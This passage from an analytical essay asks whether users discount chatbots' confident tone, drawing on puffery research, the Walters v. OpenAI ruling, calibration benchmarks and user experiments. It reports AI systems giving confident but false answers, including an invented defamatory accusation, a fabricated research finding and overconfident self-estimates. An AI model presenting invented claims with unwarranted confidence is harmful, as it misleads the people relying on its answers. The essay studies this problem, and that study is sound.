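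The legal scholar Richard Posner had argued that buyers would come to disbelieve puffery after enough disappointments. But Haan and Berkey found that experience with a product did more than any other factor to make people believe puffery about it. This may be only because people who like a chocolate bar keep buying it and also agree with praise of it. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that regular use makes people sceptical.

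Puffery can change how a product seems to people who have tried it. Jerry Olson and Philip Dover (1978) served coffee they had overbrewed to make it especially bitter. Drinkers who had first read that it had "no bitterness" were significantly more likely than the others to believe it wasn't bitter.

More recent studies measure choices instead of beliefs. Timmons, McElvaney and Lunn (2019), in *An experiment for regulatory policy on broadband speed advertising*, tested 367 broadband customers in Ireland. Each person chose among four fictional providers, two slow and two fast. At each speed, one provider used a technical-sounding but empty label, such as "Lightning Fast", and charged more than the other, which used ordinary sales talk such as "Great Value". The advertisements stated the actual speeds, so the label added no information, but 21 percent of participants paid extra for it.

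Some of those people may have been careless, since every version of the first task included the labels. In a second task, which had a control group, participants chose among four packages from one provider. The researchers randomly gave the fastest and most expensive package a meaningless technical label, an ordinary sales label or no label. The ordinary label moved people towards faster packages. The technical label had no clear effect overall. It seemed to attract people who had earlier picked a fast provider and put off those who had picked a slow one, but the researchers had not predicted this pattern.

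Some participants then read a page explaining which speed terms mean something and which don't. The page improved their understanding, and people who had fallen for a label the first time became less likely to do so again. But the share of all participants who overpaid did not clearly fall in any group. Not everyone ignored the labels, even though the page covered the exact words they were about to see.

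Results from real markets are mixed. *Why 'charming' matters* (University of Missouri, 2026) describes a study by Michael Thomas that tracked more than 219,000 Airbnb listings as hosts reworded their descriptions. Adding a word like "charming" or "cozy" raised bookings by about 0.2 percent, roughly as much as adding an objective detail. The effect is tiny, but it should be zero if buyers ignore such words, as courts assume. Guests' reviews suggest they didn't regret their bookings, so the words may have influenced them without misleading them.

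Buyers of online businesses seem more skeptical. In a study of over 2,100 sales on the marketplace Flippa, listings with puffery sold about 12 percent faster but for 66 percent less on average, according to Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* (2025). Buyers may have offered less to sellers who exaggerated, or owners of weak businesses may exaggerate more. Either way, buyers didn't treat the puffery as meaningless. If they offered less because of it, they were either discounting the claims or reading them as a sign that the seller was in a hurry.

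Even a perfectly rational buyer might respond to puffery. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2014), in *Persuasive Puffery*, show this with a mathematical model in which buyers don't take praise at face value. Few people will believe a restaurant that boasts of "the world's best hotdogs", but because it could have praised its hamburgers instead, a sensible customer can conclude that the hotdogs are the better choice there. If the seller can tell what each buyer wants and praises exactly that, buyers in the model discount the praise completely.

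That last result fits the argument about tone, since the seller would have given the same praise whatever the product was like. But the model describes how buyers would act if they reasoned correctly about the seller. In the broadband experiment, one in five real buyers paid extra because of wording that gave them no reason to.

### The reader in *Walters v. OpenAI*

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the Georgia court used the state's ordinary defamation test when it found that ChatGPT's story about Mark Walters did not state "actual facts." The court considered how a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist, Frederick Riehl, would have understood the story (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025), not how a typical ChatGPT user would have.

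Riehl's position was unusual. He sat on the board of the foundation involved in the lawsuit and already knew about the case. As Goldman notes, he also knew that his version of ChatGPT had a cutoff date earlier than the filing of the lawsuit. According to Tedone, he got the false summary only after a series of failed attempts. During the session, ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the link he had given it, and had correctly summarised passages he pasted in, so he had an accurate account to compare with the false one. Within about 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was invented.

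OpenAI's disclaimers counted in its favour, but Riehl also had reasons to distrust this particular answer, and those were much better grounds for doubt than a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Suppose an employer checking Walters's background had received the same text, knowing nothing about the lawsuit and having read only the notice. The employer would have had no special reason to doubt the accusation, and the court's reasoning about Riehl would not settle whether it was defamatory.

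The finding about meaning was one of three independent grounds for the decision, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, so OpenAI would have won without it. The same judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons. A confident tone can't mislead a reader who believes nothing in the answer, and Walters failed to show that Riehl ever believed the accusation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

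The Munich court that ruled against Google in 2026 was considering a different audience, members of the public with no inside knowledge of the two publishing companies. The two courts applied different laws, and their decisions are compatible. It may be reasonable to expect readers to doubt an answer when they have specific evidence against it, but not when they know only that AI makes mistakes. Neither court considered whether an answer's tone could mislead someone separately from its content.

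### Four conditions

The practices in which a convention really does remove deception have four things in common:

- Both sides know the convention and can count on each other to know it.
- The setting has clear limits, so people can tell when the convention applies.
- What people know is specific enough to correct by.
- Speakers can still step outside the convention and speak seriously.

Poker meets all four conditions. Puffery does not clearly meet the first, since people disagree about whether to believe it, and Kahn's salesman did not meet the third. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how far chatbot users meet the first, but the other three depend partly on how chatbots work.

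The limits of chatbot overconfidence are unclear. A bishop could recognise an empty compliment by its place at the end of a letter, but nothing marks where a user should start or stop ignoring how sure a chatbot sounds. In one conversation, a chatbot may write a sales pitch, where the user probably expects exaggeration, then a bedtime story, then an answer about painkillers, all in much the same assured style.

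How specific a user's knowledge must be depends on what it is supposed to correct. Knowing that a chatbot sounds equally sure when it is wrong is enough for a user to discount its confident tone, but not to identify the wrong answers. To identify them, Riehl needed facts about the lawsuit and the software.

The requirement that speakers can still be serious is a problem for the argument about tone, which needs the tone to be constant. A chatbot with a constant tone has no way of showing when it does have good grounds. People avoid this problem by using the convention only in certain situations. A servant who says "not at home" to a caller can give a plain answer to a firefighter who asks whether anyone is upstairs, and both know that the convention no longer applies.

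A chatbot could do something similar by giving its confidence separately, for example as a percentage beside each answer. If the percentages were well calibrated and users knew to judge the chatbot's confidence by them alone, confident wording would not mislead them. The user with the painkiller would see "55 percent" beside "eight tablets" and would probably check the leaflet.

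## What users know about chatbot overconfidence

Premise 1 of the argument is that users expect chatbots to sound sure whether or not they are right. Users can know that chatbots sound this way only if it is true, and most of the examples so far have assumed a chatbot whose tone never changes. Real chatbots hedge some of their answers, and how overconfident they are depends on the model and the task.

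### Whether hedges mark the wrong answers

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's confidence by asking it for a percentage, which few ordinary users do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) instead studied the hedges that chatbots add unprompted. They asked five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

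When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, usually without indicating it. Only 27 percent of the wrong guesses contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The rate for wrong answers to the complete questions was 22 percent, which is not clearly lower.

Across both versions, 75 percent of wrong answers had no hedge. But the models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and only 11 percent of their right ones, so the hedges were somewhat informative. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for unhedged answers.

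These figures imply that the models were right about 56 percent of the time when they answered. The table shows how three readers who know this would estimate the chance that an answer is right. The last reader assumes, as in the earlier example, that the source sounds sure in 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones.

| How the reader treats hedges | Unhedged answer | Hedged answer |
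|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 56% | 56% |
| Gives them the weight they deserve | 60% | 36% |
| Treats them like a person's | 79% | 15% |

About five in six answers had no hedge. On those, a reader who ignores hedges is off by only 4 points, but on the hedged answers the same reader is 20 points too confident. A reader who treats the models' hedges like a person's is off by about 20 points on both kinds of answer. So premise 1 is roughly true of these models, but a user who concluded that the models' wording never matters would miss some useful warnings.

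These models are not the ones behind the most popular chatbots, and the researchers told them to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. Hedges are also hard to classify. The two scorers at first agreed only moderately about which answers were hedged, and reached full agreement after rereading their definitions. They counted answers with words like "likely" as unhedged. Almost none of the wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely".

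A chatbot's hedge may not have a fixed meaning, even if the user notices it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models use the same hedging phrase at very different levels of internal confidence from one set of questions to another. A user who has learned what "probably" means when a chatbot answers easy questions may misread it on hard ones.

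### Overconfidence in recent models

Tests in which chatbots state their confidence as a percentage cover newer models. They don't measure tone directly, but they show whether chatbots are overconfident in general, and so whether users could know that they are.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read numbers off charts. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the task was to spot AI-generated faces. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), it was to name the author of a piece of writing. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers models that check text for invented claims. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to predict which open mathematical problems it could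 solve.

The table gives each model's average stated confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Task | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.8 |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | −7.8 |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.5 |
| Spotting AI-generated faces | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| Spotting AI-generated faces | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |
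| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | +3.0 |
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | −9.5 |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | +6.3 |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +38 |
| Checking for invented claims | GPT-6 Sol | +16 |
| Solving open problems | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | +51 |

A user who had learned that chatbots are overconfident and always subtracted 10 points from their stated confidence would do well with Gemini 3.1 Pro on charts, but would increase the error with the Claude models, which were already underconfident. Chatbots that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98 percent confidence on average, but Gemini made more than five times as many mistakes.

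A chatbot's overconfidence can depend more on the task than on the model. Among the other models in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the set of questions explained 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model explained only 15 percent. The largest gap in the table comes from an unusual task in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose the mathematical problems itself, keeping only those it gave at least an even chance of solving. This probably favoured the problems it was most overconfident about. It predicted that it would solve about 62 percent of the 87 problems in the main analysis, but it solved nine, or about 10 percent.

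The model's predictions were still useful for choosing between problems. It solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. But in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of guessing writers' ages, five of six models had confidence that was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong.

The facts about chatbot overconfidence also change quickly. In the study of AI-generated faces, most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models tested in July were close to calibrated. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's benchmark of factual recall and hallucination (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first in November 2025 because of its low hallucination rate. On the company's current board, Google's Gemini 4 models have both the best overall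 score and the lowest hallucination rate.

Older chatbots came closer to the constant tone that the argument depends on. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent, however good or bad their explanations were. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the stated confidence of Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B was much the same on easy and hard questions. But models' stated confidence was higher when the researchers asked them to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. People who begin their questions with "You are an experienced pharmacist" may therefore get more confident answers that are no more accurate.

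Users can learn not to trust how confident a chatbot sounds, but they can't learn a correction for it, because chatbots are sometimes overconfident, sometimes well calibrated and occasionally underconfident. If a clock is always ten minutes fast, by contrast, people who know this can subtract ten minutes.

### Confidence in their own answers

Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help much. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a possible answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as the user's suggestion. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers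 measured confidence. The effect ranged from under 2 points for one model to over 40 for another.

The researchers traced most of the models' poor calibration to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, and putting the questions in a chat format made calibration slightly worse still. The public mostly uses trained models in a chat format, the worst-calibrated combination in the study.

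A user can partly avoid this overconfidence by presenting the chatbot's answer as their own, as in "I think the limit is eight tablets. How likely is that to be right?" This reduced overconfidence in the experiments, but a user would have to know about the problem to try it, and the models tested are older and smaller than the leading ones.

### Three things a user might know

Users could know any of three things about a chatbot's mistakes:

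- that it is sometimes wrong;
- that its tone is a poor guide to when it is wrong;
- how often it is wrong on a particular kind of question.

Chatbot overconfidence can cancel the misleading implication only if users know that chatbots sound surer than they should. Someone who knows only how often a chatbot is wrong can still be misled by how sure it sounds.

Error rates for particular kinds of question would be more useful to the user with the painkiller, but they are the hardest of the three to find. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots whose accuracy on current news differed substantially between regions of the world. Few users could guess the error rate for their own region, or for one class of medicines.

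What users learn from experience about a chatbot's tone depends partly on which answers they check. Suppose someone uses chatbots like those that Sadi and colleagues tested, and checks every hedged answer but only one in ten of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, about 110 are hedged and wrong, and about 330 are unhedged and wrong. The user finds all of the hedged mistakes but only about 33 of the unhedged ones, so about three-quarters of the mistakes they find had a hedge. They could reasonably conclude that the chatbots usually hedge when they are wrong, although three-quarters of the chatbots' mistakes had no hedge.

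### What surveys show

Most users know that chatbots make mistakes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 81 percent said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, though a third of them said it happened only rarely. The other 19 percent said it had never happened, which could mean that their chatbots were right or that they didn't notice the mistakes.

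YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that 17 percent of Britons who use AI to find facts have never noticed it being wrong or making things up. Among those who use it for this every day, the figure is 11 percent.

Knowing about mistakes doesn't lead most people to check every answer. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39 people said they never verified answers, 14 said they always did, and the rest checked some of the time. Respondents were nearly neutral on average about the statement "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise" (3.10 on a five-point scale), but opinions varied widely, with some people starting out believing the chatbot and others not. Ninety-five percent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate.

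Reported trust in chatbots depends heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. When YouGov asked people to rate their trust in chatbots as a source of facts from 0 to 10, 14 percent of Britons gave a score of 6 or more, compared with 43 percent of people who use chatbots daily to find facts. In a survey by the British consumer group Which?, reported by TechRound, nearly half of people who searched the web with AI trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65 percent of frequent users.

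People who use chatbots for a particular purpose tend to rate them well:

- Among British users who asked chatbots about politics before the 2024 election, 87 percent found them more accurate than inaccurate, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025).
- Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health information find it at least somewhat helpful, according to a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026).
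- Only 8 percent of Americans used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, but 71 percent of those people used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to Pew figures reported by Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*.

People who use a chatbot to check other sources presumably think it is fairly reliable, and they may be right. None of these answers shows how people interpret its tone.

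YouGov also found that people who often notice mistakes trust chatbots less. Of those who noticed them often, 21 percent gave a trust score of 6 or more, compared with 35 percent of those who rarely or never did. But readers who trust a chatbot less may still be influenced by how sure it sounds. In the earlier arithmetic, lower trust reduces a reader's starting odds but may leave the likelihood ratio unchanged.

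For example, one user thinks a chatbot is right 86 percent of the time and ignores its tone. Another starts at only 67 percent, or odds of 2 to 1, but gives its confident tone as much weight as a person's, which triples the odds to 6 to 1. Both end up 86 percent confident in the answer. They might well give a pollster the same trust score, although only one of them fits premise 1.

To tell these users apart, a pollster would have to ask something like "When a chatbot is wrong, does it usually sound less sure than when it is right?" No published survey seems to have asked this. Warren and colleagues asked whether answers were believable, accurate, trustworthy or biased, but not how sure they sounded. Their closest question was how important it would be to know when a chatbot is not confident, and 79 percent said this was important for health advice. Perhaps these people have noticed that they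 can't tell this from the wording, but they could also want the information without having thought about the wording.

The same researchers interviewed eight AI users about possible confidence labels, and some clearly expected confidence to be a sign of accuracy. One said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume "okay, you double-checked, you verified", and would not check for herself. Another said he would be "very mad" about a wrong answer with a high-confidence label and would probably stop using AI. Eight people are too few to generalise from, and an explicit label is a stronger assurance than a confident tone. Still, people who already thought a chatbot's confidence was no sign of accuracy would be unlikely to react in either way.

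### Disclaimers and press warnings

Users have had plenty of chances to learn that chatbots make mistakes. Which? notes that most AI search tools include a disclaimer about this. But the usual disclaimer is a general warning that doesn't mention the chatbot's tone.

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article by Bittel, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer warns that "users may not be as skeptical as they should be" because chatbots answer so confidently. The article describes a study in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after various tasks. People lowered their estimates after doing badly, but the chatbots generally didn't. On average, Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 drawings, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right.

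In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) warns about chatbots' tone after asking Claude to summarise a paper he had written. The summary claimed that poetry improves memory by 27 percent, but the paper had nothing to do with memory. He writes that the summary had "the confident tone of an abstract", and he caught the mistake only because the paper was his.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put chatbots' "confidence problem" in the headline of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Someone who read past the headline would learn which questions about British life to be careful with, which may be more useful than a general suspicion of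 chatbots' confident tone.

Users can learn about the confident tone from these warnings, but the warnings don't make it common knowledge. Unlike a notice in the chatbot itself, articles reach only some users.

The articles may also reach many people who don't need them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, found that about nine in ten had heard of chatbots but only about half used them. Most of the non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason for not using them, so some of the people most aware of the problem don't use chatbots.

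The same survey found that 60 percent of Americans read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had. Someone who can't tell that a summary came from an AI has no reason to apply what they know about how AI sounds.

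## Whether users still read confidence from AI answers

If a chatbot's sure tone conveys no confidence to its users, it should neither make the chatbot seem sure nor change what they do with its answers. One of these effects can occur without the other. The known liar's neighbours still understand that he is claiming to be sure, but they ignore the claim. The driver with the stuck fuel gauge doesn't treat the needle as a sign of how much fuel is left. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to ask people both how sure the source seemed and how far they trust it.

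### Confidence attributed to silent machines

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, asked people how confident an AI seemed. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants looked for a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed in every choice, from 0 to 100. A program generated the choices and response times of both from records of real people doing the task, so the robot and the person behaved alike. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

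Later experiments changed the task, the timing and the description of the AI:

| What participants watched | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, with human-like timing | 54 | 46 |
| Finding the pattern, with fast, machine-like timing | 64 | 52 |
| The same, with a "computer algorithm" instead of a robot | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing which of two countries has more people | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

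The gap was widest when participants began watching and shrank as they saw more choices, but it didn't disappear. There was no gap for emotions, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at reading faces.

The last experiment supports that explanation. Participants watched two algorithms make choices and learned after each one whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. The feedback then stopped, and both algorithms were right 65 percent of the time. Participants rated the one with the better history as more confident, by 59 to 55. So people who learn that a chatbot makes many mistakes may come to see it as less confident, but a 25-point difference in accuracy moved the ratings by only 4 points.

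These agents used no words. Participants saw only which option the agent chose and how quickly, but they still judged how sure it was. A user who ignored a chatbot's wording might therefore still think it was confident, because they expect machines to be good at the task.

As the pattern became easier to see, participants raised their ratings for the person about twice as much as for the robot. They seem to have expected a machine's confidence to depend less on how hard the question was, which offers some support for premise 1, that users expect chatbots to sound sure whether or not they are right. But they didn't expect the robot's confidence to be constant, since they still rated it as more confident when it was right or responded quickly.

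In another of the experiments, participants could change their choice after receiving advice. They did so more often when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, so they weren't hearing confidence and then ignoring it. However, that experiment didn't ask how confident the adviser seemed, so the higher confidence may not be what persuaded them.

These results are weak evidence about people who know chatbots are overconfident. Colombatto and Fleming registered their plans for the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for less than five months. In addition, their participants judged robots and algorithms, which may not bring chatbots to mind.

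### Strong, plain and hedged wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether an AI's wording affects people's willingness to use its answers. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", so they had little except the wording to go on. They then chose either to use the answer or to look it up later.

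On average, participants relied on 65 percent of the strongly worded answers, such as those beginning "It is definitely", and on fewer of the answers with moderate or weak wording. They relied even more on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is". Grice's remark about speakers who volunteer their certainty would explain that result. But it counts against the argument about tone, which seemed most plausible for plain statements.

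The researchers describe their results as evidence of *overreliance*, which means acting on AI answers that are wrong. But a 65 percent rate of use isn't excessive in itself. On a separate set of questions, about 85 percent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right, so a person who accepted all of them would usually have been right too. The experiment shows that people treat confident wording as a reason to accept an answer, but it doesn't show that they give it too much weight.

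### Where hedging is the norm

The Japanese part of the study comes closer to testing premise 2, that a tone conveys nothing about confidence unless hearers expect it to vary. Japanese speakers tend to hedge their answers normally, with phrases such as "I think", and GPT-4o does too. When the researchers prompted it to express its confidence, 59 percent of its expressions in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4 percent in English.

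Japanese bilinguals relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, although they should have relied on the AI less in Japanese if they took Japanese hedges at face value. Rathi and colleagues think these readers discounted the hedges because hedges are so common in Japanese. If they are right, readers should also discount a chatbot's confident tone when it uses that tone for nearly everything.

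However, the same readers also relied more on *strongly* worded answers in Japanese, at a rate of 79 percent, compared with 66 percent for English answers across all the bilingual groups. They may have been more willing to accept answers in Japanese whatever the wording, in which case the result is not evidence about hedges.

But premise 2 can also explain why both rates rose. Suppose two sources are each right 80 percent of the time. One rarely hedges, doing so in 10 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. The other usually hedges, in 80 percent of its right answers and 95 percent of its wrong ones. A reader who knows these habits should give their answers the following chances of being right:

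| Source | Hedged answer | Unhedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely hedges | 50% | 86% |
| Usually hedges | 77% | 94% |

Hedged and unhedged answers are both more accurate when they come from the source that usually hedges. Its hedges are therefore weak evidence of a mistake, and its rare unhedged answers are strong evidence that it is right. Its overall accuracy is still 80 percent because most of its answers are hedged, and those are less accurate than its unhedged ones.

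German bilinguals also relied less on strongly worded answers in German, where strong wording made up 53 percent of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence, than in English, where it made up 42 percent.

In every language, participants still relied on strong wording more than on weak wording, so even a familiar habit only weakened the effect of the words. Speakers of Japanese or German also share their habits with millions of others and learn them over many years of conversation. Chatbot users have had much less time to learn how chatbots talk, and the chatbots keep changing.

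### Confidence labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues put explicit confidence labels on AI advice. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles.

In eight cases the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. In seven cases the researchers reversed the labels, and in the other five the label showed moderate confidence. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched and by 2 points when they didn't.

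These numbers show that participants followed the labels. High confidence made them more prone to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The researchers' index of this tendency was 0.46 for high confidence and 0.14 for low confidence. Low confidence led to *underuse*, which means rejecting the AI's right answers. On a similar index of underuse, low confidence scored 5.96 and high confidence 0.53. The 2-point result therefore reflects harm from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the gap.

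The high and low labels matched the advice eight times and misled seven times, so they were almost worthless as a guide over the whole session. Participants used them anyway. They couldn't have known at the start that the labels were unreliable, and the researchers had kept wrong and mismatched advice out of the first three puzzles so that people wouldn't distrust the AI too early. Still, the result suggests that people don't quickly stop using confidence labels that are almost uninformative.

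A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Warren and colleagues, who surveyed how people check AI answers, also showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer. It was about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100. Most screenshots also showed a sign of confidence or a list of sources, while a control group saw only the answer.

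Signs of confidence had a small effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. On a five-point scale, people gave answers with a sign of high confidence an average rating of 3.77, and answers with a sign of low confidence 3.62. Whether the answer was actually right affected ratings about as much.

After the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct, the type of label or source list no longer made a clear difference to trust. This doesn't help the argument about tone, because people who know that a dose is wrong no longer need to judge it by the chatbot's confidence, while the user with the painkiller has to decide before finding out whether the dose is right.

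Ratings in the control group were often no different from those in the other groups. People may have paid little attention to the labels, or the unlabeled answer may already have sounded about as confident as a labeled one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every group's answers had the chatbot's ordinary tone.

### Varying cues and a constant tone

The clearest effects so far come from experiments in which confidence varied from one answer to the next. Rathi and colleagues showed each person a mixture of strong, moderate, weak and plain wording, and Fregosi and colleagues mixed high, medium and low confidence labels. If Premise 2 is true, people will still read confidence from cues that vary like this. A person could respond strongly to these cues but ignore a tone that never changed.

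An experiment that shows each person only one tone is therefore a better guide. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran one with 800 online workers. Each worker saw a picture, a short moral scenario, and an AI's verdict with its reasoning. The researchers planted an error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail) in most of the explanations. They also worded the explanations to sound hedged ("might"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("without doubt").

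When asked, 50 percent of those who read the hedged version said the reasoning contained an error, compared with 47 percent for the neutral version and 40.5 percent for the confident one. These rates appear to include explanations with no planted error, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The researchers found that the effect was strongest when the AI had left out a step, which was also the hardest kind of error to notice.

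Confident wording didn't clearly change how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the AI, but it seems to have made them less critical. A survey about trust would not have detected that effect. The user with the painkiller might not notice that a warning about other medicines is missing, even without feeling any special trust in the chatbot.

This is some of the best evidence that an AI's tone can affect people who haven't just seen it use a different one. But a single answer can't show a reader that the tone is constant, so the workers may have assumed that this AI would hedge when in doubt. The confident version also used emphatic words, which have a meaning of their own, and the neutral version was already slightly hedged, so the experiment didn't test plain statements like "eight tablets". Unlike questions of fact, moral scenarios also have no right answer that readers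 can look up.

Another single-answer experiment varied how conversational the AI was. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes work by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which 477 people each asked one health question and a chatbot gave them false information. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot's style was more conversational, even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

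The conversational style seems to have worked by weakening what the researchers call the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. The experiment shows that a machine's manner can make people less wary of it even when they know it is a machine. It doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because an answer can be friendly whether or not it hedges.

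### Answers that all sound equally sure

A few studies did not deliberately vary how confident the AI's answers were, which is closer to the situation the argument describes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants' confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer.

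Nothing the participants noticed in ChatGPT's answers made them less sure when it was wrong. Half of them knew a good deal about language models, but there were too few participants to tell whether that knowledge helped. The study also can't show how much of their confidence came from ChatGPT's tone rather than its reputation or its arguments.

The same researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and participants never learned which answers were correct. Some answers came with explanations, which made people more likely to accept them, including the wrong ones. People were less likely to accept wrong answers that came with links to sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves.

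An explanation implies that the AI has grounds for its answer. A user who has learned to ignore a chatbot's certainty could still be misled by its explanation. If the chatbot adds that eight tablets is the limit "because each contains a low dose", the user can't judge that reason just by knowing that chatbots sound too certain.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

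This suggests ordinary AI wording leaves out information readers would use. It doesn't show that the wording caused the whole overestimate, because people may have overestimated the models before the experiment. A reader who starts from odds of 9 to 1 when the right figure is 4 to 1 will be too confident even if they give the tone no weight.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares AI answers that showed no uncertainty with answers that displayed it in one of three ways. People who saw no uncertainty rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.25 out of 5. Two of the displays lowered this, to 4.09 and 3.96. The third, which marked uncertainty in small pieces of text, made no clear difference. Seeing no warning seems to have left people surer, but the displays may also have made them doubt answers that were right. In every group, people were more confident when the AI was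 correct, so they had some way of judging its answers apart from the display.

People might learn from experience that a chatbot's tone is uninformative, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people repeatedly took advice from an AI. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only when they received the correct answers afterwards. Without that feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them as much as one that was always right.

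Those experiments concern accuracy, but the same difficulty applies to tone. Users can discover that a chatbot sounds just as sure when it is wrong only if they know when it is wrong. A person who uses chatbots heavily may therefore still not satisfy premise 1.

The experiments make it unlikely that most people ignore an AI's apparent confidence. People respond to it when it varies, and Park and colleagues found an effect even among people who saw only one tone. The Japanese and German results suggest that people can learn to give less weight to a common way of speaking, as premise 2 requires, but the evidence supports only partial discounting. None of these studies tested whether a constant tone still affects users who already expect it.

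### A direct test

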